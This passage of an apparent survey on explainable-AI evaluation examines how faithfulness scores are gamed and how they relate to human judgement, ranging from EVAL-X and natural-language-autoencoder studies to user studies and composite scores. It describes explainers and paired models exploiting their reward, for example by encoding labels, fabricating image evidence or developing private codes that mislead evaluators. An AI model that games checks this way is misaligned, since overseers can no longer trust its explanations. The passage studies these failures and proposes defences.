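Hsia and colleagues found two ways to avoid detection. The first was to pick the words in a film review that were most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier had predicted. The classifier labeled 92.5% of reviews correctly. The evaluator labeled 83.7% correctly from ten words chosen this way, and 92.4% from 100 words. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the ten-word explanations passed, but explanations of one word (61.5%) or five words (77.6%) did not.

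In the second, they searched each review for words that the evaluator associated with the desired label. With access to the evaluator, one word is enough to pass the accuracy test. Without access, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and passed with explanations of 50 words or more.

The first method chooses words that suggest the classifier's answer, as "dreadful" suggests a bad review. But it would choose the same words for any classifier that gave the same answer, whatever that classifier relied on, so a high EVAL-X score does not show that an explanation is faithful.

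*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding the answer if the choice of features provides information about the answer beyond what the features' values provide. The paper proves that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But when explanations have to be short, one that encodes can outscore one that does not.

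Suppose a lender decides mortgages by payment record and car loans by income. Its decision matches the relevant fact 90% of the time. Half of the applicants have good payment records, half have high incomes, and half want mortgages, and these three things are unrelated. Each explanation may name only one fact.

- Method A names the payment record for mortgages and income for car loans. It never reveals that the type of loan determined which fact mattered.
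- Method B always names the payment record.

An evaluator that sees only a bad payment record gives refusal a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 for a mortgage and 0.5 for a car loan. The EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual decision:

Method A: 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

Method B: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61

Higher is better, so Method A wins, although it encodes and Method B does not.

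This can happen even when nobody intends to cheat. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, an explainer trained against an evaluator of this kind. Puli and colleagues ran it on pictures in which the color of one part determined which of two animals set the label. When REAL-X could select only one part, it selected the relevant animal in every picture and left out the color, as Method A leaves out the type of loan.

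Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding. On the animal pictures, the penalty lowered the encoding explanation's score from −0.41 to −0.87. That is below the score of an explanation that always showed the same part, which was −0.61 with and without the penalty. The penalty depends on trained models, so errors in those models could also lower the score of an explanation that does no encoding.

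### Training explainers on the score

If a score measures what developers want, training an explainer to maximize it seems reasonable. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that explainers trained to imitate older methods may adopt those methods' biases. Training on deletion and insertion curves instead uses the model's actual responses. *Less is More* (2025) argues for judging attributions by objective faithfulness metrics rather than by human judgment. Even Hsia and colleagues say that optimizing a benchmark within its rules is not mere gaming, because benchmarks exist to inspire such efforts.

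Schinagl and colleagues' explainer produces a heat map in 0.016 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for a method that optimizes each image separately. To stop it from exploiting quirks of individual pixels, they trained it to rank regions of varying size and position instead of pixels, and penalized isolated peaks. With three extra optimization steps per image, it had the best deletion and insertion scores on one image classifier. Some of the improvement carried over to a score it was not trained on, the average drop in confidence when the map masks the background. On that score, it did worse than the best existing method on the same classifier (12.5% against 11.2%, lower is better) but better on a second classifier (7.8% against 9.3%).

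Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimized heat maps for the insertion score alone. On VGG16, an image classifier, the maps scored 0.729, while the best standard method scored 0.487. But their deletion score was the worst of all the methods (0.185, where lower is better), and the maps broke up into scattered fragments.

When Zhang and McMillan started from a completely black image, the same optimization made VGG16 predict the requested category 94.7% of the time, so the optimizer was creating evidence that wasn't in the picture. They also switched off the internal channels that had supported the model's original prediction. The optimized maps kept 79% of their insertion score, while the standard methods' maps kept 36% to 42%, so most of the high score came from parts of the network that had mattered less to the original prediction. When they blocked optimization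 steps that moved the network's internal activity away from its original state, the insertion score fell to between 0.489 and 0.566, depending on the blocking rule, but the deletion score improved.

Developers also use scores to train models that describe a network's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that uses two language models. One describes a pattern of internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. Anthropic, where the researchers work, reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved.

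But a description can support a good reconstruction and still contain false details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a publicly released pair of such models whose reconstruction score was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably reduced the score. The test misses some cases where the reconstruction does depend on a claim, so 2% is a lower bound, but the score evidently reflected the general topic much more than the details.

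*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar gap. The true description always had a better reconstruction score than descriptions of other activity, but it beat fluent versions with false claims in only 56% to 64% of comparisons. Further training may make the details worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation, or invented content, increased as reconstruction improved. This is compatible with Anthropic's report, since a description can convey more about the topic while containing more invented details.

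Dingeto also tried rewarding descriptions whose claims affected the reconstruction. The reward rose, but individual claims showed no improvement in an independent check. The model had mostly merged and rearranged sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

When language models explain their own answers, a further problem is that training changes both the model and its explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning changes to the prompt that influenced its decision and for leaving out those that didn't. A model that mentioned every change would lose reward whenever one had no influence. Under this formula alone, though, a model could earn full reward by letting every change influence it and mentioning them all, which would make its explanations accurate but the model worse.

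### Choosing settings and scores

A developer can also improve the reported score without changing the model or the explainer, by changing how the test removes features. Suppose a model's output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, removing x₂ lowers the output by 5 and removing x₁ lowers it by 3, so an explanation that ranks x₂ first scores better on a deletion test. If removal means lowering a feature by 1, the drops are 1 and 3, and the opposite ranking scores better. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves a related result for linear models. When the evaluator replaces features by adding random noise, the methods that rank features by the model's weights alone do best on both deletion and insertion, so a developer who sells such a method has a reason to prefer noise.

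Selective reporting can also make a method look better without changing its explanations. In Zhang and McMillan's results for VGG16, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of any method (0.039) and the worst insertion score (0.098). An advertisement could truthfully present it as the most faithful method tested by leaving out the insertion scores.

### Selection without cheating

Scores can become less informative even if everyone is honest. Suppose a team tries 20 equally faithful explanation methods and publishes the one with the highest score. If each measured score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the published score will on average be about 0.09 above the true value, because choosing the highest score favors methods whose errors happened to raise their scores.

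Schuff and colleagues looked for a long-term version of this effect on the public leaderboard for HotpotQA, where systems answer questions and select the sentences that support their answers. The leaderboard ranks systems by how closely their answers and sentences match those chosen by people. The researchers collected human ratings of ten submitted systems and calculated how these ratings correlated with the leaderboard score in a moving 12-month window. The correlation fell from moderately positive to low and, for some ratings, negative.

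They interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law. Developers kept submitting systems designed to do well on the leaderboard, and there is no sign that anyone cheated. The evidence is limited because, with only ten systems, each window contains just a few. Later systems may also have been closer in quality, which would lower the correlation even if the score still measured quality equally well.

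A developer could use any of these methods to deceive an auditor, but an honest team can end up with the same misleading number. Evaluators need safeguards in either case.

### Which remedies work against which problem?

More realistic test inputs are the most direct defense against Hsia and colleagues' wrapper. If a review still read naturally after the evaluator removed the important words, the detector could not tell it from an ordinary review, and any special treatment would also change the predictions that users see. Slightly more realistic inputs are not enough, since the wrapper worked with a detector that was 79% accurate. Realistic inputs also don't prevent explanations from encoding the label. EVAL-X's evaluator was trained on texts with missing words, and such explanations still passed.

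Using several scores helps expose an explainer tuned to one of them, as the deletion score did with Zhang and McMillan's maps. It does little against the wrapper, which improved both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on BoolQ. The explainer also needs to be tested on scores it wasn't trained on. *DeepFaith* (2025) trains an explainer on examples filtered by ten faithfulness metrics, so a metric outside those ten would test it better. Requiring developers to report every score they calculated prevents them from hiding the bad ones.

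Comparison with a random baseline can reveal when high scores are too easy to get, as random networks did for descriptions of internal features. If a classifier is under suspicion, an evaluator could remove random words and check whether its confidence drops as much as when the explanation's words are removed. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each explanation method, so their results do not show whether this test would expose a detector tuned to one method. A random baseline is unlikely to catch encoding, because words chosen to signal the label should predict it better than random words do.

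A comparison with the full input is more useful there. *Don't be fooled* (2023) found that when explanation methods had access to the true label, a few selected features could predict the label better than the full input could. Unless the evaluator is inaccurate, this means information about the label has leaked into the selection.

Fixing the settings in advance stops developers from choosing them after seeing the results. Schinagl and colleagues averaged their scores over black, gray and blurred replacement images, so one lucky choice matters less. Neither practice stops anyone from training an explainer on the chosen settings, and publishing the settings makes that easier. Keeping the evaluator secret may not help much either, since Hsia and colleagues raised scores using imitations of it.

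Testing with an independent evaluator can reveal explanations that work only with the evaluator used in training. In experiments with artificial texts, Dingeto found that the two language models developed private codes, in which false statements gave the second model useful information. When he replaced the second model with one trained separately, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

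Schuff and colleagues recommend periodically rechecking scores against people. These checks can reveal that a score has lost its value through years of selection, if developers have not tuned their systems to the same people and examples. They would not reveal the wrapper, because people would see the same predictions and explanations as before. To find it, an evaluator would have to test the model itself, for example by comparing its confidence on short natural reviews with its confidence on fragments of long ones.

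## Do the scores match what people judge and what they can do?

Researchers can compare an explanation score with how people rate explanations, whether explanations help people predict the model's outputs, or how well people make decisions when given explanations. Most studies have found only a weak relation between explanation scores and these three measures. The measures also disagree with one another, so a score that matched one perfectly could still match the others poorly.

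### Ratings, predictions and decisions

In the lender's case, a rating would be an applicant's opinion of how clear the refusal letter was. A prediction test would measure whether a loan officer who had read some of these letters could predict which applications the model would refuse next. A decision test would measure whether the letters helped the officer catch mistaken refusals.

A model's simulatability is how well people can predict its behavior. Hase and Bansal measured two forms of it in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the model's output when that input is changed.

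Trained undergraduates made 2,166 predictions about two models in 39 tests. One model classified film reviews, and the other estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the chance of a correct prediction of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For incomes, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3 points. Both intervals include zero, but they do not rule out a small benefit.

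For the income model, LIME had the highest average rating (5.4) and raised prediction accuracy by 11 points. A combination of four explanation methods had nearly as high a rating (5.1) but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

People can also misjudge their own understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes earlier research in which people rated their understanding of a system lower after taking a test on it.

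*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared all three measures. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what a simulated AI would decide about the fat content of 24 plates of food. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with explanations. The AI misjudged a quarter of the plates. Its explanations showed either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

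| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People making real decisions preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The prediction task did not reveal this, because people did equally well with both kinds of explanation. Overall accuracy would have hidden it too, because the AI was right about three plates in four. By the figures in the table, people were correct about 74% of the time with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists.

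The researchers suspect that the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but someone judging a plate of food can skip the explanation and accept the advice. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them think harder about the explanations.

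### Localization scores and decisions about images

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared scores with people's performance on a decision task. The 320 lay users and 11 machine learning experts each saw an image, an image classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Most also saw one kind of explanation.

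Some participants saw heat maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activity, or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Another group saw a map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

The pictures came from ImageNet, which mostly shows familiar things, and Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. The researchers selected equal numbers of images that the classifier got right, images that it got wrong, and images that they had altered slightly to fool it. These are the lay users' average accuracies:

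| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. On the dogs, extremal perturbation maps and similar images both made users significantly less accurate than having no explanation. But even on one task, the mix of cases can change which explanation looks most useful. When the researchers dropped the altered dog pictures and weighted the rest to match their frequency in the original dataset, similar images came out best. With them, users were right 82.9% of the time, against 81.1% for a rule that accepted the classifier's label whenever its confidence was high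 enough.

The experts also did better with similar images (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM maps (68.0%), but only five or six of them used each.

Nguyen and colleagues then calculated three localization scores, which compare a heat map with a box that a person has drawn around the object:

- The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest point lies inside the box.
- Intersection over union divides the area that the highlighted region and the box share by the total area that they cover.
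- Weakly supervised localization draws a box around the highlighted region and checks whether its intersection over union with the human box exceeds 0.5.

For Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet, these scores correlated at 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 with the accuracy of users who saw the maps. Even the highest correlation would account for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on the dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

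These results are a good reason not to treat localization scores as evidence that a map will help people. They are not evidence against faithfulness scores, because localization scores measure overlap with a human-drawn box, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

The comparison also used only unaltered images that the classifier had labeled correctly, so the right answer was always to accept the label. It therefore did not test whether the scores predict how well people catch mistakes. As few as two users saw some combinations of image and explanation, which makes the accuracy figures for those combinations noisy, and that noise would push the correlations toward zero.

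### Faithfulness scores and people's predictions

A more direct test of faithfulness scores comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and measured how well heat maps taught them to predict an image classifier. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its outputs for seven new images without any maps. The score for an explanation method is, in simplified form:

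utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations ÷ accuracy of people trained without them

People who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted a husky-or-wolf classifier's output 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those who had seen no maps. This gave Grad-CAM a utility of about 1.34 on this task.

The researchers used three tasks, each with its own classifier. The husky-or-wolf classifier relied on the background, so the maps could reveal a bias. The second classifier distinguished two families of leaves that people could not separate by shape. The third often confused two species of fox, and the researchers tested whether maps could help people understand its mistakes.

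| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

No method significantly helped with the foxes. Saliency shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. It was one of the two least useful methods for the huskies but one of the two best for the leaves, so no general ranking of these methods could be right for both tasks. Saliency maps are fine-grained, which suits the veins and edges of a leaf better than a snowy background.

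Colin and colleagues compared each method's utility with its scores on deletion, insertion and μFidelity, a form of faithfulness correlation. All three scores predicted utility poorly. Some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores, and the researchers suggest the relation may even be negative. But there were only six methods per task, and none helped with the foxes, so the evidence for a negative relation is weak. There is stronger evidence that a good deletion score does not guarantee usefulness.

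The researchers think the maps failed on the foxes because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts did. Someone who learns that a fox's ears mattered still doesn't know whether their shape, size or color did. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. If they are right, a map could be perfectly faithful to the classifier and still not help.

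Correlations like these leave open whether the scores measure faithfulness badly or faithfulness makes little difference to people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the explanations' correctness at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. In the experiment, 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions about artificial time series, where neither prior knowledge nor visual intuition could help them.

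Some drops in the correctness of explanations reduced people's accuracy, but others did not. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, instead of making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. Average accuracy can hide this pattern. An average of 70% on a two-way choice could mean that everyone is right 70% of the time, or that two-fifths of people are always right and the rest guess.

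The experiment suggests that even a perfect measure of faithfulness would predict people's performance only moderately well. A weak correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a faithfulness score is invalid.

### Scores and ratings

Schuff and colleagues, who found signs of Goodhart's law in a question-answering leaderboard, also compared scores with human ratings more broadly. They tested the ten systems submitted to the leaderboard and five artificial ones, which combined correct or random answers with correct, random or excessive supporting sentences. Five crowdworkers rated each system on 25 questions. They judged, for example, whether the selected sentences helped them decide if the answer was correct, and whether the sentences helped them understand how the system had reached it.

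Most correlations between automatic scores and these human measures were below 0.5 on Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the score and the human measure put 75% of pairs of systems in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

Scores for the answers were closely related to people's ratings of answer correctness. In an analysis that sorted the measures into related groups, the leaderboard's main score did not share a group with any human rating, but three other scores shared one with the ratings of explanations. One of the three, LocA, measures how often the answer appears inside the selected sentences rather than elsewhere. The grouping is tentative because the analysis covers only 15 systems, but the leaderboard may have used the wrong score when better ones were available.

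Schuff and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of free-text explanations. Kayser and colleagues tested ten automatic scores on three datasets of questions about images, and the highest average correlation with human ratings was 0.29. Clinciu and colleagues tested 11 scores, and the best reached 0.39. In that study, people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated with each other at 0.82, so noisy ratings are less likely to explain the scores' low correlations. However, people who liked an explanation in general could have rated it higher on both.

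More recent studies have reached similar conclusions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined Shapley explanations in 3,735 interactions between people and AI systems. Standard scores poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations and how confident they felt in their decisions. Confidence is an unreliable guide to good decisions, as trust was in the food experiments.

If no existing score matches people's ratings, researchers could train a model to predict the ratings from several scores. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tried this with counterfactual explanations. Individual scores were only weakly related to ratings, and the relation varied greatly between datasets. Even the best models explained only a limited part of the variation in ratings, and adding more scores often made the models worse. Earlier work had modeled people's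 overall judgments from their ratings of particular attributes, but the relation did not hold when automatic scores replaced those ratings.

### The Degree of Explainability

The most favorable results come from a score that measures how much a text explains, not how faithful it is. *An objective metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2023) bases this score, the Degree of Explainability (DoX), on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining means answering questions in order to produce understanding. DoX estimates how fully a text answers basic questions, such as why, how and when, about a chosen list of topics.

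Software splits the text into short statements, removes near-duplicates and uses a language model to estimate how relevant each statement is to each question. The single-number version is:

average DoX = average, over all topics and question types, of the total relevance of the statements that answer the question

Statements below a minimum relevance do not count. Sovrano and Vitali illustrate the calculation with a sentence saying that aspirin treats pain and reduces inflammation because it inhibits the production of prostaglandins. They use two questions, "why" and "how", and a minimum of 0.5. For the topic "aspirin", two statements remain after duplicates are removed. Their relevance scores are 0.8 and 0.6 for "why" and 0.6 and 0.8 for "how", so each question gets a total of 1.4. The topic "prostaglandins" gets 0.6 and 0.8 for the two questions, an average of 0.7. The statements about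 pain and inflammation fall below the minimum, so those two topics get 0. The average DoX is (1.4 + 0.7 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.525.

Sovrano and Vitali tested DoX using two earlier studies. In the first, 103 people used a credit approval system that had rejected an application, then took a quiz with questions such as what a "hard inquiry" is. About half saw only the standard explanation, and the others could also explore material from 58 web pages. In the second, 89 students used different versions of a system that predicts heart disease. The extra material raised DoX from 0.50 to 7.45 for credit and from 0.17 to 8.65 for heart disease, and people who had it did significantly better on the quiz questions whose answers were not in the standard explanation.

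This shows that DoX rises when a text contains more relevant information and that people can use that information. The result is more objective than a satisfaction rating because the quiz answers were right or wrong. But the comparison was easy because one group had many pages of relevant material and the other had none, so a count of relevant pages might have done as well as DoX.

Across the systems, the correlation between DoX and quiz results was 0.62, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). These figures are consistent with a comparison of only four data points. DoX also ignores presentation, so versions of the heart disease system with the same material would have the same score even though they could differ in how well they helped people.

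DoX also does not check whether the text is true, so a detailed but false refusal letter could score well. Sovrano and Vitali say that DoX needs a separate measure of correctness and cannot fully replace user studies. They recommend it as a cheap early test, because a system with a very low score is unlikely to do well with users. The evidence supports this use better than it supports using DoX to rank two reasonably complete explanations.

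### Replacing people with models

Some researchers avoid user studies by having a second model make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model of the same design as the one being explained to predict that model's outputs, with explanations added to the input. Explanations score higher the more they improve its predictions. The paper cites earlier evidence that such a model can stand in for human understanding, and that simulatability correlates with people's ratings of usefulness. Hase and Bansal's results are a reason to be cautious about that correlation.

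*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as simulators can bypass the explanation. A capable model may be able to work out the likely output from the input alone. As with descriptions of internal features, evaluators can check for this by giving the simulator explanations from the wrong cases. If it relies on the explanations, its predictions should get worse. Even then, the test would show only that a model can use the explanations, not that a person such as a tired loan officer can.

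### Is agreement with people the right test?

One of the nine practitioners interviewed for *ExCritique* said that "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." This is a sensible test when people can judge the quality being scored, such as clarity, but a poor one for faithfulness scores, because people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's finding that people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. A score trained to match these people's trust would have rated the misleading explanations higher.

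Comparisons with the words that people mark as evidence have a similar problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods with good faithfulness scores often fail to pick out those words. To find out whether a method is at fault, Bastings and colleagues planted a misleading shortcut, such as a particular word, in the training data. They confirmed that the model used the shortcut, then checked whether each method ranked it near the top.

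Prediction is a better human test of faithfulness, because people have to be right about the model rather than the world. But an explanation could give away the output, so Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test. People could also do well by guessing the true answer, so the researchers balanced the husky and fox images to make the classifier wrong half the time. With these precautions, good predictions are evidence that the explanations contained accurate information about the model, though poor predictions are harder to interpret because people may not have understood a faithful explanation.

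Decision tests are most relevant to someone who wants better decisions, but they can miss unfaithfulness entirely. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants working with ImageNet images did about as well with maps that did not depend on the classifier as with Grad-CAM maps. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, where people had to predict the classifier's output, Grad-CAM was far more useful than a map that did not depend on the classifier. The comparison is rough because the tasks and images differed, but it fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation can help people without describing the model.

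The right test of a score therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. If a lender claims that its explanations help loan officers catch mistakes, it needs to test them with loan officers, whatever their deletion score. To support a claim that the explanations reveal whether a model uses gender, the lender needs to test them on a model known to use it and check that gender appears in the explanations even when applicants would find another reason more convincing.

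## Can several scores be combined into one?

An evaluator can combine any set of scores into a composite score, but must decide how much of one quality to give up for another. A lender that wants refusal letters to be faithful, stable and short might use a composite score to choose between explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues list several proposals for combining explanation scores, including weighted sums and harmonic means, but find no consensus on how to do it.

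### Four recipes

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It assumes a fixed exchange rate, so a given gain on one score always makes up for the same loss on another, however bad the other already is.
- An average rank orders the explanations on each score and averages their positions. It ignores the size of the gaps, so a lead of 0.001 can count as much as a lead of 0.5.
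- TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) imagines an ideal explanation with the best value found on each score, and a worst one with the worst values. It then calculates distance from the worst ÷ (distance from the worst + distance from the ideal). Because distances square the gaps, the exchange rate varies with how far an explanation is from either extreme.
- Minimum thresholds reject any explanation that falls short on any score. Nothing can make up for a failure, and improvement beyond the threshold earns nothing.

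The three-feature model shows how much depends on the weights. The rationale {x₃} had a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.5, while {x₁} had 0 and 0.4. Lower sufficiency is better, so it enters a weighted sum with a minus sign:

composite = w × comprehensiveness − (1 − w) × sufficiency

{x₃}: 0.4w − 0.5(1 − w) = 0.9w − 0.5

{x₁}: 0 − 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4w − 0.4

{x₃} has the higher combined score only when w is above 0.2. At 0.2, sufficiency counts four times as much as comprehensiveness, so {x₃}'s lead of 0.4 on comprehensiveness balances its deficit of 0.1 on sufficiency. Nothing in the model determines whether w should be 0.1 or 0.5. The weight has to be based on what someone wants the explanation for, such as a task with known payoffs.

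Choosing thresholds takes the same kind of judgment. If we require a comprehensiveness of at least 0.1 and a sufficiency of at most 0.6, only {x₃} qualifies. If we lower the sufficiency limit to 0.45, no explanation qualifies.

### Rescaling and extra candidates

Evaluators often rescale scores before adding them, so that a score with large values doesn't dominate the total. Min–max scaling sets the worst value among the candidates to 0 and the best to 1. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) min–max scales two versions each of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averages the four results, and combines that average with the model's task performance at three weights.

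With {x₁} and {x₃} as the only candidates, min–max scaling turns both the 0.4 lead on comprehensiveness and the 0.1 lead on sufficiency into a lead of 1. At w = 0.3, the unscaled sum prefers {x₃} (−0.23 against −0.28), while the rescaled one prefers {x₁} (0.7 against 0.3). The weight at which the winner changes depends on the recipe:

| Recipe | {x₃} wins when w is above |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, unscaled | 0.2 |
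| Weighted sum, min–max scaling | 0.5 |
| Weighted average of ranks | 0.5 |
| TOPSIS with its usual scaling | 0.14 |

A published weight therefore means little unless the evaluator also publishes the scaling.

Min–max scaling also makes the result depend on which other candidates are present. Suppose someone adds an empty explanation that names no features. Its comprehensiveness is 0 and its sufficiency is 0.9, so it is worse than {x₃} on both scores and no better than {x₁} on either. But it widens the sufficiency range from 0.1 to 0.5, which reduces {x₃}'s rescaled deficit from 1 to 0.2. At w = 0.3, {x₃} now scores 0.86 and replaces {x₁}, which still scores 0.7, as the winner.

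*PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on decisions with several criteria, reports the same effect: adding an option that was worse than every other reversed the order of three pairs. Its remedy is to fix the ends of each scale without looking at the candidates. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) also recommends fixed ideal and worst points for TOPSIS. Fixed limits are easy to set for comprehensiveness and sufficiency when the model's output is a probability, because both scores must lie between −1 and 1. Infidelity has no upper limit, so the evaluator would have to choose one.

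Fixed scales can't help average ranks, because a position in a list always depends on what else is in it. Suppose five scores, with equal weights, rank methods A and B, and then someone adds method C:

| | Rank on scores 1–3 | Rank on scores 4–5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, before | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, after | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

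C is worse than B on all five scores, yet its arrival puts B ahead of A.

This also happens with real data. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied a benchmark of language models on 57 school and university subjects, ordering the models by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length. In 44 subjects, adding one model could flip the order of two others. In world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate of the group, moved Claude 3 Opus below GPT-3.5 because Llama-2's speed fell between theirs.

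### What does Arrow's theorem imply?

Problems like these lead some researchers to cite Arrow's theorem, a result about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. To apply it here, treat each score as a voter and each explanation as a candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives five conditions for a rule that turns the voters' rankings into one. In terms of scores, they are:

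- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- If every score prefers A to B, so does the combined ranking.
- No single score always gets its way.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each score orders those two.

No rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more candidates. Averaging ranks violates the last condition, as adding C showed. Majority voting between pairs satisfies it but can produce a cycle. On formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three scores.

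The theorem covers only rules that combine rankings, so it doesn't rule out a weighted sum of scores on fixed scales, which also uses the size of the differences between scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that rankings alone contain too little information. But using these differences requires deciding how a unit of one score compares with a unit of another, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

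Real scores also don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so, as Gordienko and colleagues point out, the theorem does not apply directly to a particular benchmark. Across their combinations of models, scores and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy plus speed and length. Composites that mix faithfulness, stability and simplicity are probably closer to the last case, though the study did not test explanations.

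The conditions are also less compelling for scores than for people. Ignoring a voter is unfair, but a developer who cares only about faithfulness can reasonably rank explanations by a single faithfulness score. And the theorem can't explain the conflict between {x₁} and {x₃}, because it applies only when there are at least three candidates.

### Composites in use

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, tested 24 combinations of explanation method and image classifier on computer-generated birds. Each bird has five removable parts, such as a beak and a tail. The training images included birds with missing parts, so images with parts removed were not unfamiliar to the classifiers. Their combined score is the plain average of scores for three qualities. Completeness measures whether the explanation identifies the parts the classifier needs and leaves out irrelevant ones. Correctness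 compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with how much the classifier's output drops when each is removed. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for different species highlight the right parts.

BagNet, a network that classifies images from small patches, came first with 0.90. The paper gives every component, so anyone can try other weights. BagNet stays first unless completeness gets more than about 63% of the weight or correctness more than about 83%, so the winner hardly depends on the choice of equal weights. The weights matter more for second place, where Grad-CAM on one classifier and Chefer LRP, a method for transformers, both average 0.86. By the published figures, Grad-CAM is ahead if contrastivity has less than a third of the weight, and Chefer LRP is ahead if it has more. First place is not secure either, because retraining some of the other classifiers changed the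 average by up to 0.039, more than BagNet's lead of about 0.03.

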